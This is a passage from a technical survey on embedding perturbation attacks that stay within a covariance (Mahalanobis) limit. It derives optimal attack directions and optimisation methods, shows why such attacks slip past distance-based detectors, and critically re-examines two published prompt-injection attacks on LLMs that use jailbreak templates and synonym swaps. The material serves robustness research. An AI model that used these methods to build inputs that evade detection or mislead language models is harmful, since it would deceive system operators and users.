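If A is the identity, the attacker wants to move the embedding as far as possible in ordinary distance, and the best perturbation lies along the axis of greatest variance. If A = wwᵀ, the solution is again Σw, with λ = wᵀΣw. If A = Σ⁻¹, the objective and the constraint are the same quantity, so every perturbation on the edge of the ellipsoid gives the same objective value.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari call the largest λ an attackability index and use it to guarantee that some predictions cannot change. For a perturbation applied directly to the embedding, the index is the largest variance. In the linear model, the prediction of a classifier with weights of length 1 therefore cannot be flipped if the score's distance from the threshold is at least ε times the largest standard deviation. This guarantee is stricter than necessary in the example, where it requires a distance of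 1 although 0.62 is enough for that w. They also warn that the problem has no finite answer if a perturbation in some direction can move the target without counting toward the limit.

A defender can learn little from an altered vector about the covariance matrix that limited the attacker. *SHERLOC* (Choi, Ma and Alfeld, 2026) studies attackers who solve this quadratic problem and asks whether their limits can be inferred from their attacks. It proves that for linear models the same perturbation is optimal under many combinations of objective, limit and assumed model. Its method reproduced the attacks almost perfectly on synthetic data. But when it tried to recover the matrix that limited the attacker, given the matrix's eigenvalues and needing to find only its axes, its score fell from 1.00 in 2 dimensions to 0.17 in 8 and 0.07 in 16, where 0 means no better than the starting guess.

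### Why norm-limited attacks stand out

The reverse problem is to find the perturbation of fixed Euclidean length that makes an embedding least likely under a Gaussian model. For an embedding at the mean, this perturbation lies along the axis of smallest variance. *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models* shows that the same holds for a single perturbation added to every embedding, because x − μ averages to zero, which leaves only δᵀΣ⁻¹δ to maximise.

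For a particular embedding away from the mean, the solution is

δ = (tΣ − I)⁻¹(x − μ),

where t is a number that sets the length. Along an axis with variance v, this multiplies the embedding's own deviation by 1/(tv − 1). Since t must exceed 1 divided by the smallest variance, the factor is positive everywhere and largest on the narrowest axis. In the example, take an embedding one standard deviation out on each axis, at (1, 0.2), and allow a step of length 0.5. The formula gives δ ≈ (0.03, 0.50), which raises the Mahalanobis distance from 1.4 to 3.6. A step of 0.5 outward along the wide axis raises it only to 1.8.

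The same paper reports an attack on RealNVP, a neural network that assigns likelihoods to images. On portrait photographs, the average unlikeliness score was 2.9 for clean images, 5.8 with random noise and 24.9 after 50 steps of the attack. RealNVP isn't Gaussian and was tested on images rather than embeddings, but the gap between noise and attack fits the Gaussian model's prediction that a perturbation's direction matters a great deal.

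A norm limit gives an attacker no reason to avoid abnormal embeddings. If w has length 1, the norm-limited attack moves a distance r along w, and its Mahalanobis length is r√(wᵀΣ⁻¹w), which gives the most weight to low-variance axes. For the same gain, its squared Mahalanobis length is (wᵀΣw)(wᵀΣ⁻¹w) times that of δ*. This factor is 1 if w lies along a single principal axis and can reach (κ + 1)²/(4κ), where κ is the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest. That maximum is 6.8 for the example's κ of 25 and about 2,500 for a κ of 10,000.

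The effect on a distance detector follows directly. If s is the number of standard deviations by which the original score lies above average, δ* changes the squared distance from the mean by exactly

(s + ε)² − s².

An attack that moves a document's score from one standard deviation below average to one above leaves the distance unchanged. If scores are normally distributed, raising an average document to the top one in a million takes ε = 4.75 and adds about 23 to the squared distance. For Gaussian embeddings with 768 dimensions, the squared distance has a standard deviation of 39, so a threshold on it would rarely detect this change. A norm-limited attack with the same gain would add up to 153 on average if κ were 25, which is nearly 4 standard deviations.

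The covariance limit makes the attacker move along Σw instead of w, which can take more ordinary distance for the same gain. The extra distance depends on the angle between w and Σw, and a lemma in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* shows that the cosine of this angle is never below 2√κ/(κ + 1). For κ = 25 this bound is 0.38, so the attacker may have to move up to 2.6 times as far as along w. In search the extra distance may often be small, because a query vector that lies mainly in high-variance directions is already close to parallel with Σw. The extra distance matters when a database limits how far a stored vector may move in ordinary distance as well as in Mahalanobis distance.

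Measurements on real data agree, though none of them uses text embeddings. Erdemir and colleagues compared perturbations of similar average length on a Twitter spam detector that works from account statistics. The mean squared Mahalanobis length was 2.1 with a uniform limit and 1.28 with a limit based on the covariance of legitimate accounts. The gap might have been wider with an exact solution, since their procedure shortens a step until it fits the ellipsoid and does not turn it towards Σw. For the detector trained with uniform perturbations, they also certified that 35% of 1,000 spam accounts could not escape detection under a norm-limited attack, compared with 80% under a covariance-limited attack with the same nominal radius of 0.3. The radii have different units, so part of this difference could come from scale.

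In images, *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) found that the directions of highest variance contribute very little to adversarial perturbations. Directions of intermediate variance each appeared to contribute more than those at either extreme, so attacks on real classifiers seem not to concentrate on the smallest-variance axis as the Gaussian theory predicts. But *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection* (2022) found that attacked images were easiest to tell from clean ones along the directions of least variance. A small deviation there can be conspicuous even if most of the perturbation lies elsewhere.

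### Vulnerability as a mismatch between two metrics

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* uses these observations to explain why classifiers are vulnerable. Its model has two Gaussian classes with means a and −a and a shared covariance Σ. The most accurate classifier uses the sign of wᵀx, where w = Σ⁻¹a. Dividing by the variances helps accuracy because a small but reliable difference between the classes is good evidence. It also makes the classifier sensitive to tiny movements along low-variance directions, which a norm-limited attacker exploits.

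Substituting these weights into the formula for δ* gives Σw = ΣΣ⁻¹a = a. The covariance-limited attack moves straight along the line between the class means. With a = (1, 0.2) and the example's variances, an embedding at the first class's mean can reach the boundary in two ways:

| Attack | Movement | Ordinary length | Mahalanobis length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest in ordinary distance | (−0.08, −0.38) | 0.39 | 1.92 |
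| Shortest in Mahalanobis distance | (−1, −0.2) | 1.02 | 1.41 |

The first attack barely moves the embedding but changes its narrow coordinate by almost two standard deviations. The second moves it to the midpoint between the classes, where the evidence is balanced. Under a covariance limit, then, the attacker gains no advantage from the narrow directions. The size of the perturbation needed to flip the classification depends on how far apart the classes are in units of their own spread.

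The paper proves that the damage depends on how uneven the variances in Σ are. The attacker weighs the loss of likelihood under the classifier's Gaussian model against a penalty C on the length of δ. The increase in loss is the sum, over axes with variance v, of (1 + 1/(Cv − 1))² − 1. For a fixed total variance, this sum is smallest when the variances are equal. With C = 50, the example's variances of 1 and 0.04 give an increase of 3.04, while two variances of 0.52 give 0.16. This increase measures lost likelihood, not the number of flipped labels.

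Training on norm-limited attacks changes the covariance that the classifier learns, to

½Σ + (1/t)I + √(Σ/t + ¼Σ²),

where t falls as the attacks get larger. Like shrinkage, this raises the small variances relative to the large ones, so the classifier relies less on narrow directions and gives up some accuracy. *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2024) adds that, with plenty of data, the kind of adversarial training makes no difference if all the features belong to one type. This fits the idea that the geometry of an attack matters only when directions differ in usefulness or robustness.

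The best experimental support comes from images. In one experiment, researchers slightly altered CIFAR-10 pictures so that a classifier assigned them randomly chosen labels, and trained a new classifier on the altered pictures with those wrong labels. The new classifier still labeled 63.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that predict the classes in ordinary pictures. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) lists several other proposed explanations, including the build-up of many small effects in nearly linear high-dimensional models and outputs that respond too strongly to their inputs. These could all operate together, and the two-metric model does not exclude them.

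Matching the limit to the data doesn't make an arbitrary model safe, either. *Robust Linear Regression* (2023) gives a two-coordinate example in which the true rule has weights 1/√m and 1, and the attacker can move the first coordinate by up to r√m but the second by only r/√m. For large m, a predictor that ignored the first coordinate would lose almost no accuracy, and the attacker could barely change its output. Ordinary gradient descent keeps that coordinate, and the ratio of its worst-case error to the best achievable grows without bound as m grows. The attacker's ellipsoid in this example does not come from the data's covariance, since the data vary equally in both directions, but the formula ε√(wᵀΣw) shows the same danger for embeddings. A weight or query component too small to matter for ordinary text can still give the attacker a large gain if it lies along a direction in which the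 limit allows long steps.

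## How are the problems solved when there is no formula?

The formula δ* = εΣw/√(wᵀΣw) is exact only when the score is linear in the embedding and a single covariance limit applies. It fails if a multilayer network computes the score, if the database requires unit length and the step is long, or if the attacker can change only the encoder's input. In these cases, the attacker starts from a permitted point and improves it step by step using the gradient g, which lists how fast the score rises with each coordinate. For a linear score, g is w, so each method can be checked on the two-coordinate example with variances 1 and 0.04, w = (0.6, 0.8) and ε = 1, where no permitted perturbation raises the score by more than about 0.62.

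### Gradient steps in whitened coordinates

Projected gradient ascent alternates a step along the gradient with a correction that returns to the permitted region. The correction is easiest when the region is a ball, so the attacker whitens first. The Cholesky factorisation writes Σ = LLᵀ, where L is a matrix with zeros above its diagonal that acts as a square root of Σ. Setting δ = Lu turns the ellipsoid into a ball of radius ε, just as Σ^(1/2) did in the derivation of δ*, and the gradient with respect to u is Lᵀg. Each round then does the following:

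- u ← u + αLᵀg, with g taken at x + Lu and α the step size
- if ‖u‖ > ε, then u ← εu/‖u‖

In the original coordinates, the step moves δ by αLLᵀg = αΣg, which is the direction the formula gives. In the example, L = diag(1, 0.2) and Lᵀw = (0.6, 0.16). Any step long enough to leave the ball is rescaled to u = (0.97, 0.26), so one round is enough to reach δ* and its gain of 0.62.

Shrinking a plain gradient step to fit the ellipsoid, as Erdemir and colleagues do, gains only 0.25. More rounds don't help, because each one adds another multiple of w to a vector already parallel to w, and shrinking changes only the vector's length. With a nonlinear score, the gradient changes between rounds, so the direction can change too, but the method still favours narrow axes, where the limit allows little movement.

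Zhang, Jin and colleagues do whiten, and they also re-estimate Σ between rounds. To find the shortest vector in an ellipsoid around x, they repeat the update t ← t − αLᵀ(Lt + x). They rescale t to length 1 after every update, although their appendix notes that a point inside the unit ball should stay where it is. The unnecessary rescaling changes the answer only when the origin is inside the ellipsoid, because otherwise the shortest vector lies on the ellipsoid's surface.

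### The nearest point of an ellipsoid

The plain gradient also works if the correction moves the perturbation to the nearest permitted point instead of shrinking it. In *Towards Assessing and Characterizing the Semantic Robustness of Face Recognition*, Pérez, Alfarra and colleagues (2022) attack face recognition this way by altering five attributes of a generated face, such as pose and smile. Each attribute has its own limit, and they project each step onto the ellipsoid these limits define.

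For a covariance limit and a point y outside it, the nearest point minimises ‖δ − y‖² subject to δᵀΣ⁻¹δ = ε². Introducing a Lagrange multiplier μ, a number that sets how strongly the limit pulls, and setting the gradient to zero gives

δ = Σ(Σ + μI)⁻¹y.

Along an axis with variance v, the coordinate yᵢ becomes vyᵢ/(v + μ), so the narrow axes shrink most. Only μ is still unknown, and it solves

sum over i of vᵢyᵢ²/(vᵢ + μ)² = ε².

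The left side falls steadily as μ grows, so there is exactly one positive solution in any number of dimensions. Pérez and colleagues find it by bisection, repeatedly halving an interval that contains it. *Algorithms for Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality for Certain Hamilton-Jacobi Equations* (2016) uses Newton's method, starting at μ = 0 and stopping when μ changes by less than 10⁻⁸. *Identification of simple reaction coordinates from complex dynamics* (2016) also prefers Newton's method, because each step takes little computation and, near the solution, roughly doubles the number of correct digits.

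In the example, a step with α = 1 leads to y = (0.6, 0.8). Solving the equation gives μ ≈ 0.148 and δ ≈ (0.52, 0.17), for a gain of 0.45. The gain rises to 0.59 in the second round and 0.62 in the third. A very long first step would have reached the maximum in one round, because the point of an ellipsoid nearest to a faraway target in direction w is the point with the largest wᵀδ.

### Steps on the unit sphere

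A rule that ‖z‖ = 1 confines z to a curved surface. The Riemannian gradient method, which takes its name from the geometry of such surfaces, repeats two operations:

- r = g − (zᵀg)z
- z ← (z + αr)/‖z + αr‖

The first removes the part of the gradient that would only change the length of z. What remains lies in the tangent plane, the flat plane that touches the sphere at z. The second takes the step and rescales the result to length 1. *Differentiable Geometric Indexing for End-to-End Generative Retrieval* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) bases the training of a search index with unit-length embeddings on the same operations. In the earlier search example, where the runner-up has a cosine of 0.80 with the query, r has length 0.6 and a step with α = 0.057 raises the cosine to 0.82.

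Many implementations skip the first operation, step along the whole gradient and rescale. The difference is smaller than it looks. Since

z + αg = (1 + αzᵀg)z + αr,

rescaling gives the same point as a Riemannian step of size α/(1 + αzᵀg). Trouble starts when zᵀg is negative and α is large. The denominator can then approach zero, which makes the effective step enormous, and past zero the vector flips to the other side of the sphere. Tokarchuk, Bakker and Niculae (2025), in *Keep your distance*, make the same objection in geometric terms: the sphere is not a convex set, and projection onto it is undefined at the origin and jumps abruptly nearby.

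They also compared the two methods on an image classifier with 200 classes, training one unit vector per class and pushing the vectors apart. With 50 numbers per vector, switching from projected to Riemannian steps raised accuracy from 41.7% to 42.6% and the smallest distance between two class vectors from 1.22 to 1.46. With 100 or 200 numbers, accuracy rose by only about 0.2 points, and they give no error bars. In a second test they spread 24 points over an ordinary sphere, and Riemannian steps did better for most of the objectives they tried. The equivalence above does not apply to that test because it used Adam, an optimiser that rescales each coordinate of the gradient separately.

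These were training tasks that move vectors a long way. An attacker who starts at x and takes short steps keeps 1 + αzᵀg close to 1, so they should see little difference between the methods.

### Unit length and a covariance limit together

A database may enforce unit length while a detector limits the Mahalanobis length of the change. The best small step from the current point z then follows the direction already derived for vectors of length 1, with z and g in place of x and w:

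v = Σ(g − νz), with ν = zᵀΣg / zᵀΣz.

The attacker takes the step and rescales the result to length 1. If the rescaled point lies outside the ellipsoid around x, the attacker moves it back towards x along the sphere until it reaches the ellipsoid, using bisection to find the stopping point.

If x = (0, 1) in the example and w is the query, the cosine is again 0.80. With ε = 0.2, the step is (0.2, 0) and the predicted gain is 0.12. Rescaling gives z = (0.196, 0.981), which gains only 0.10 and has a Mahalanobis length of 0.22, above the limit. Sliding back to the limit gives z = (0.182, 0.983) and a gain of 0.096. The gain is smaller than predicted because the sphere is curved. Moving sideways lowers the second coordinate by 0.017, and because embeddings vary little along that axis, this uses up a noticeable part of the limit.

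For a linear score, we can often be sure of finding the best answer. Replacing ‖z‖ = 1 with ‖z‖ ≤ 1 makes the permitted region the overlap of a solid ball and an ellipsoid. *Fast Projection Onto Convex Smooth Constraints* (Usmanova, Kamgarpour and colleagues, 2021) gives a method for projecting onto such overlaps. It assigns a multiplier to each limit and searches over the multipliers, discarding part of the remaining range at each step. Projected gradient ascent with this projection finds the best point of the overlap. If that point has length 1, it is also the best permitted point on the sphere.

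The relaxed problem is guaranteed to have a solution of length 1 when x + δ*, the best point in the ellipsoid if the ball is ignored, has length 1 or more, because the ball constraint then binds. This is usually the case when an attacker moves a document towards a query it already resembles, since δ* then has a positive component along x. If x + δ* is shorter than 1, the relaxed problem may give only an upper bound on the gain.

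### Penalties for a nonlinear encoder

Projection requires direct control of the embedding. An attacker who alters token vectors E inside an open encoder h obtains z = h(E), and the set of inputs whose output meets the limit has no simple shape to project onto. The usual answer is to move the limit into the objective. With D² = (h(E) − x)ᵀΣ⁻¹(h(E) − x), the attacker maximises

f(h(E)) − C·D²

by ordinary gradient steps on E, where f is the score and C is the penalty's weight.

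When the score is linear and the attacker controls the embedding directly, the best perturbation under a penalty with weight C is Σw/(2C). This has the right direction, and its Mahalanobis length is √(wᵀΣw)/(2C). In the example, C = 0.31 gives length 1 and C = 0.2 gives 1.55. A fixed C therefore allows longer perturbations for queries whose scores vary more, and some of them may exceed a limit that a detector enforces. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* replaces a limit on ‖δ‖ with a fixed penalty, which causes a different problem. Its attacker maximises a quadratic loss, which can outgrow the penalty and make the best perturbation infinitely long unless C is at least 1 divided by the smallest variance. In the example, this minimum is 25.

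Lagrangian methods adjust the weight during the run. After some gradient steps on E they update

C ← max(0, C + β(D² − ε²)),

where β is a second step size. The weight rises while the perturbation is over the limit and falls when there is room to spare. Starting from C = 0.2 in the example, D² is 2.41 against a limit of 1, so C rises until it settles at 0.31.

Another approach keeps a hard limit but adjusts its radius ε to search for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) alternates a projected gradient step with a change of ε that moves the limit closer to the classifier's decision boundary. Applying the same procedure to u instead of δ would search for the label-changing perturbation with the smallest Mahalanobis length.

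Where projection is possible, a penalty may be unnecessary. For example, *Beyond Decision Boundaries* (2026) trains a network to perturb pairs of inputs so that a fixed model's embeddings of matching inputs move apart and those of non-matching inputs move together. Its objective includes a penalty on the size of the perturbation, but the penalty's weight can be zero because clipping and projection already bound the size.

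All of these methods need gradients. *Riemannian Dueling Optimization* (2026) formulates an attack on image classifiers that requires only a comparison of which of two perturbed images is closer to fooling the model. This attack also works on a sphere, but its sphere fixes the length of the perturbation, not the length of the altered input. With any method, an attacker who needs real text still has to search for tokens that produce the chosen vector.

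### When is the answer the best possible?

Maximising a linear score inside a ball, an ellipsoid or their overlap is a convex problem, and so is finding the point in one of these sets closest to a target vector. In a convex problem, a point that no small step can improve is the best point overall, so the starting point doesn't matter.

A quadratic objective on a sphere is not convex. For example, Zhang, Jin and colleagues start from the problem of maximising the Mahalanobis distance from x over unit vectors z. With the example's variances and x = (0.6, 0.8), an attacker who starts next to x and climbs anticlockwise around the circle stops near (−0.16, 0.99), at a distance of 1.2, while climbing clockwise leads to (−0.01, −1.00), at a distance of 9.0.

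An exact solution exists all the same. Write the task as minimising ½zᵀAz − bᵀz over unit vectors, which here means A = −2Σ⁻¹ and b = −2Σ⁻¹x. *Sequential subspace methods on Stiefel manifold optimization* (2024) restates a known result that, apart from a degenerate case, the global solution is

z = (A − λI)⁻¹b,

where λ is below the smallest eigenvalue of A and makes ‖z‖ = 1. This again leaves one equation in one unknown. In the example it gives the point at distance 9.0.

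Gradient methods can reach the same point from a suitable starting point. *First-Order Methods for Nonconvex Quadratic Minimization* (2020) proves that projected gradient steps within a ball converge to the global solution if they start along b (in the sign convention used here) and the step size is at most 1/‖A‖. A rough estimate of ‖A‖ is enough. *Solving Trust Region Subproblems Using Riemannian Optimization* (2020) has a similar result for Riemannian steps of size below 1/‖b‖. The start must lie on the same side as b along the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue, and the degenerate case is again excluded.

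A random start on the sphere does not have this guarantee. *On globally solving nonconvex trust region subproblem via projected gradient method* (2022) points out that an earlier published proof of global convergence was wrong for this reason. The paper instead rewrites the problem on a sphere with twice as many dimensions, where projected gradient from a random start reaches the global solution with probability one.

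Finding the longest vector in an ellipsoid centred on x is another non-convex problem with an exact solution. It matters when an attacker targets a system that ranks by dot product without enforcing unit length. Zhang, Hadiji and Combes (2025), in *Tractable Instances of Bilinear Maximization*, reduce the problem to a one-dimensional equation and solve it by binary search. Given the original problem, the commercial optimiser Gurobi failed to find good solutions even in 3 dimensions.

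They also prove that the shape of the limit can make a problem intractable. Suppose each coordinate of the perturbation has its own fixed limit, as pixels do, and the attacker wants to move the output of a linear map as far as possible. Approximating the best answer beyond a certain accuracy is then NP-hard, so no efficient general algorithm can do it unless P = NP. Under a covariance limit, the same task is an eigenvalue problem, which can be solved efficiently.

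If a multi-layer network computes the score, none of these guarantees apply. Gradient steps find a local optimum, so attackers typically restart from several points and keep the best result. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of safety because, as Pérez and colleagues note, a successful perturbation may still exist.

### Costs, and what happens when Σ is nearly singular

| Method | One-time work | Work per step, besides the gradient | Gain in the example |
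|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, shrunk to fit | about d³ | about d² | 0.25, however many steps |
| Whitened gradient | about d³ | about d² | 0.62 after one step |
| Plain gradient, nearest point | about d³ | about d², plus d for each trial value of μ | 0.45 after one step, 0.62 after three |
| Riemannian step, unit length only | none | about d | not applicable |

Σ needs to be factorised or diagonalised only once for all attacks that use it. Cholesky factorisation takes about d³/3 arithmetic operations for d dimensions, which is 0.15 billion for 768 dimensions and 23 billion for 4,096. Zhang, Hadiji and Combes diagonalised a matrix with 1,600 dimensions in about 1.5 seconds on a laptop. With a nonlinear encoder, computing gradients through the network is likely to take most of the time. The running time of Usmanova and colleagues' method grows linearly with d, while that of standard interior-point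 methods grows as d³. The linear growth requires Σ to be diagonal already, because evaluating a covariance limit with a full matrix takes about d² multiplications.

A nearly singular Σ most harms the method that shrinks a plain gradient step. Yoo and colleagues found axes in BERT with a standard deviation of 10⁻⁶. If w has a component of 0.01 along such an axis, a step of length 1 along w has a Mahalanobis length of at least 10,000, and the method shrinks it to almost nothing. The attack then fails and the model looks robust, although the whitened step would have found a useful perturbation by avoiding that axis.

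The whitened step multiplies by L and never divides by a variance, so tiny variances cause no problems once L has been computed. Computing L can fail, however, because Cholesky takes square roots of numbers that rounding errors may have made negative. The attacker can instead diagonalise Σ, discard the axes with almost no variance and search only over the rest, which also reduces the computation per step. Whitening makes the limit round, but it can stretch an objective that is quadratic in δ, and gradient steps then converge slowly along the axes where the objective is nearly flat.

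The nearest-point formula also works when some coordinates have zero variance if it is written as Σ(Σ + μI)⁻¹y, which sets those coordinates to zero. The form with Σ⁻¹ fails in that case because Σ has no inverse. Newton's method from μ = 0 can still take dozens of steps, because on a very narrow axis each step increases v + μ by only about half. *Differential Dynamic Programming for the Optimal Control Problem* (2025) rewrites the equation before applying Newton's method to keep the iteration stable. A common rewrite sets 1 divided by the square root of the left side equal to 1/ε, because that function is almost a straight line in μ.

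Binary search is less sensitive to the eigenvalues. In tests with 500 dimensions, Zhang, Hadiji and Combes found that its running time did not grow with the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue. Random variation among the smaller eigenvalues made their Newton-based alternative about ten times slower but had no visible effect on binary search.

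## What do the published Mahalanobis attacks on language models compute?

Two linked papers from 2024, both by Zhang, Jin and colleagues, use Mahalanobis distance to attack language models. *Goal-guided Generative Prompt Injection Attack on Large Language Models* adds a distracting sentence to a question. *Target-driven Attack for Large Language Models* either adds a sentence or swaps words for synonyms. A chatbot such as GPT-4 then reads the altered text and answers wrongly if the attack works. The attacker uses embeddings only to help choose the text.

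The theory in both papers calls for an embedding as far as possible from the original. But the goal-guided attack never calculates a covariance matrix, and the target-driven attack calculates a vector that stays close to the original.

### From a wrong answer to a distance

Let x be the embedding of the original question, z the embedding of the altered one, and p(y|x) the probability that the model gives answer y to the question x. If p(y|x) and p(y|z) were identical, the most likely answer would be the same too, so a changed answer requires a changed distribution. Zhang and colleagues therefore look for the z that maximises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of

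log p(y|x) − log p(y|z)

over answers y drawn from p(y|x). It is zero when the distributions match and grows as the altered question makes the original answers less likely.

A large divergence doesn't guarantee a changed answer, though. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.6 and a wrong one with probability 0.4. Shifting these to 0.99 and 0.01 produces a divergence of 1.18 but makes the right answer more likely. Shifting them to 0.4 and 0.6 makes the wrong answer the more likely one, but the divergence is only 0.08, so an attacker who maximises divergence would choose the first shift.

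The goal-guided paper gets from divergence to distance by assuming that the embeddings of a model's answers follow a Gaussian centred on the embedding of the question, with the same covariance Σ for every question. The difference of logarithms is then

½(y − z)ᵀΣ⁻¹(y − z) − ½(y − x)ᵀΣ⁻¹(y − x).

The second term averages d/2 over answers to x, where d is the number of dimensions. The first averages d/2 plus ½(z − x)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − x), because it is centred at z instead of x. The d/2 terms cancel, so the divergence is half the squared Mahalanobis distance between x and z.

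The Gaussian assumption is hard to defend. It puts the average answer at the same point as the question, although Zhang and colleagues note that questions and answers generally occupy different regions. They start from a finite list of possible answers and switch to a continuous Gaussian to make the calculation possible. Unusually, Σ describes how much the answers to a single question vary, whereas a covariance constraint uses the variation of normal text.

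The target-driven paper by Zhang and colleagues does not assume a Gaussian. It expands log p(y|z) to second order around x. The first-order term averages to zero because probabilities sum to 1, and the second-order term gives the approximation ½(z − x)ᵀF(z − x). The Fisher information matrix F is the average of ggᵀ, where g is the gradient of log p(y|x) with respect to x. For the Gaussian model F equals Σ⁻¹, so the two derivations agree. The newer derivation covers many more distributions, but it is accurate only when z is close to x, while the attack looks for the z that is farthest away.

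An attacker who sees only a chatbot's replies does not know F. The embeddings come from BERT, which the victim models don't use, so F would describe how GPT-4's answers respond to changes in a BERT embedding. Zhang and colleagues write F = Σ⁻¹ and estimate Σ from a sample of questions.

### How a maximum became a limit

Since both papers require z to have length 1, the attacker's task is to

maximise (z − x)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − x) subject to ‖z‖ = 1.

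Zhang and colleagues simplify this problem in two steps. First, they drop the length condition and divide the objective by ‖z‖². This would be valid if doubling z always quadrupled the numerator, which happens only when x = 0. For any other x, the numerator approaches the positive number xᵀΣ⁻¹x as z approaches zero, while the denominator approaches zero, so the ratio has no upper bound.

In the second step they limit the numerator and minimise the denominator:

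minimise ‖z‖² subject to (z − x)ᵀΣ⁻¹(z − x) ≤ 1.

The distance that the attacker wanted to maximise now cannot exceed 1. The new problem asks for the point of an ellipsoid around x that lies closest to the origin. Its solution is z = λ(Σ + λI)⁻¹x, where λ is a positive number that puts z on the ellipsoid's surface. The perturbation is

δ = −Σ(Σ + λI)⁻¹x,

which is the nearest-point formula for an ellipsoid, with the origin as the target. It shrinks the embedding towards zero, most strongly along the axes with the largest variance.

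The target-driven paper's appendix uses two toy examples, both with x = (3, 2), to check that the algorithm solves the reformulated problem. Neither paper compares the result with the solution of the original problem. With two coordinates, finding that solution takes only a search around the unit circle, which gives the following values.

| | Σ = diag(4, 1) | Σ = diag(1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| Solution of the original problem | (−0.27, −0.96) | (−0.99, −0.13) |
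| Its cosine with x | −0.76 | −0.90 |
| Its squared Mahalanobis distance from x | 11.45 | 17.07 |
| Solution of the reformulated problem | (1.27, 1.49) | (2.20, 0.81) |
| Its cosine with x | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Its squared distance from x after rescaling to length 1 | 2.92 | 4.94 |
| Smallest squared distance for any unit vector | 2.85 | 4.89 |

The original problem's solutions point away from x, at angles of 139° and 154° to it. The reformulated problem's solutions point in almost the same direction as x and, when rescaled to the required length of 1, are nearly the worst choices available. If the variance is the same in every direction, the original solution points exactly opposite x, and the reformulated one is a shorter copy of x, which a system that compares embeddings by cosine could not distinguish from x.

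So the target-driven attack computes a covariance-limited shift towards the origin, and nothing in the calculation steers that shift towards a wrong answer. If Σ were the covariance of normal text, the shift would look statistically plausible. It would also be tiny, with a Mahalanobis length of 1, while two ordinary embeddings from a 768-dimensional Gaussian are typically about 39 apart.

The goal-guided attack does not solve the reformulated problem because, Zhang and colleagues write, a black-box attacker does not know Σ. They argue that the solution must have a cosine with x strictly between 0 and 1, and they look for a sentence whose BERT embedding has a cosine of about 0.5 with that of the question. The range from 0 to 1 comes from the reformulation and excludes the true maximisers in both toy examples, which have negative cosines.

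### An estimate of Σ that cannot settle

The target-driven attack estimates Σ and the altered embeddings in alternation. It starts with every altered embedding zᵢ at the average of the questions' embeddings, and then repeats two steps:

- Σ ← (1/N) Σᵢ (zᵢ − xᵢ)(zᵢ − xᵢ)ᵀ, where the sum runs over the N questions
- for each question, find the point zᵢ of the new ellipsoid around xᵢ that lies closest to the origin

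In the first round, Σ is the covariance of the questions. After that, it describes only the perturbations the attack has just chosen. Σ never depends on the victim's answers, so it lacks the link to the victim's output distribution that justified the approach. Given the same candidates, the attack would choose the same text for GPT-4 as for Llama 2.

Zhang and colleagues show that each step is a convex problem, but this doesn't guarantee that the alternation converges, because the steps minimise different quantities. In fact, it can't settle on a full ellipsoid. The second step places each zᵢ at a Mahalanobis distance of exactly 1 from xᵢ, so the average squared distance is 1. If Σ stayed the same from one round to the next, this average would be the trace of Σ⁻¹Σ, which is the dimension d, so Σ can't stay the same unless d = 1.

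In 768 dimensions, the average variance therefore falls in each round to 1/768 of its previous value, measured in units of the previous ellipsoid. The process can settle only if Σ vanishes, leaving no perturbation, or if Σ keeps variance along a single line, so that every question moves the same distance along that line. If the loop stops earlier, the result depends on the number of rounds.

The described implementation has other problems. Zhang and colleagues use 300 questions per dataset and embeddings of 768 numbers, but they give the size of Σ as 300 × 300. A covariance matrix of the 768 coordinates would be 768 × 768, and with only 300 questions it would be singular, so standard Cholesky factorisation would fail. A 300 × 300 matrix could instead record similarities between questions, but then the algorithm's multiplications would not work on vectors of 768 numbers.

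The inner loop also has a faulty stopping rule, in addition to its unnecessary rescaling. It stops when the gradient's length falls below 0.2, but at a solution on the edge of the permitted region this length equals λ, which is about 3 in the first toy example. In such cases the loop runs to its limit of 1,000 steps. Zhang and colleagues presented a version at the peer-reviewed conference ECAI 2024 with the same algorithms and matrix size.

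### Which text the attacker sends

The target-driven paper describes two ways to produce candidate texts. In token manipulation, the attacker takes the question's first subject, verb and object, finds their synonyms in the dictionary WordNet and forms every combination. In the misinformation attack, the attacker inserts the question's subject into templates from a collection of jailbreak prompts (texts written to get around a chatbot's rules), has GPT-4 rewrite them to fit, and puts the result in front of the question. In both attacks, the attacker embeds the candidates with BERT and sends the one whose embedding is nearest to the calculated vector z*.

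This rule tends to favour the mildest candidate. If z* points in almost the same direction as x, and the candidates' vectors have similar lengths, the candidate nearest to z* is roughly the one most similar to the original question. Among synonym swaps, this is roughly the one that changes the embedding least, which is the opposite of what the theory prescribes.

In the goal-guided attack, GPT-4 writes a sentence using the question's subject, synonyms of its verb and object, and a random number between 10 and 100. It repeats this until a sentence meets the cosine target, and the attacker adds that sentence to the question. The theory compares a model's answers to the question x with its answers to the added sentence z alone, but in the attack the model reads both.

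### What the experiments reported

Both papers measure success as the share of correctly answered questions that the attack turns into wrong answers,

success rate = 1 − (accuracy under attack)/(accuracy on clean questions).

The goal-guided paper tested seven versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, all now several generations old, on four datasets with 300 questions each. It reported success rates of 28–48% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, and 44–81% on SQuAD 2.0, a reading comprehension test. The target-driven paper tested two GPT models and three Llama 2 models on eight datasets. Its misinformation attack succeeded on 69–84% of SQuAD questions but only 13–20% of those in SVAMP, a set of simple maths problems.

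Some of these figures don't follow from the accuracies printed next to them. In the target-driven paper's results for token manipulation, 4 of 40 success rates differ from the formula by more than one percentage point, all of them for web-based questions. For the misinformation attack, 10 of 40 do. Six of those ten involve the two GPT models:

| Dataset and victim | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Reported success | Success by the formula |
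|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, GPT-3.5 | 77.8% | 40.0% | 61.7% | 48.5% |
| GSM8K, GPT-4 | 85.3% | 57.5% | 45.9% | 32.6% |
| Math, GPT-3.5 | 89.2% | 20.0% | 38.3% | 77.6% |
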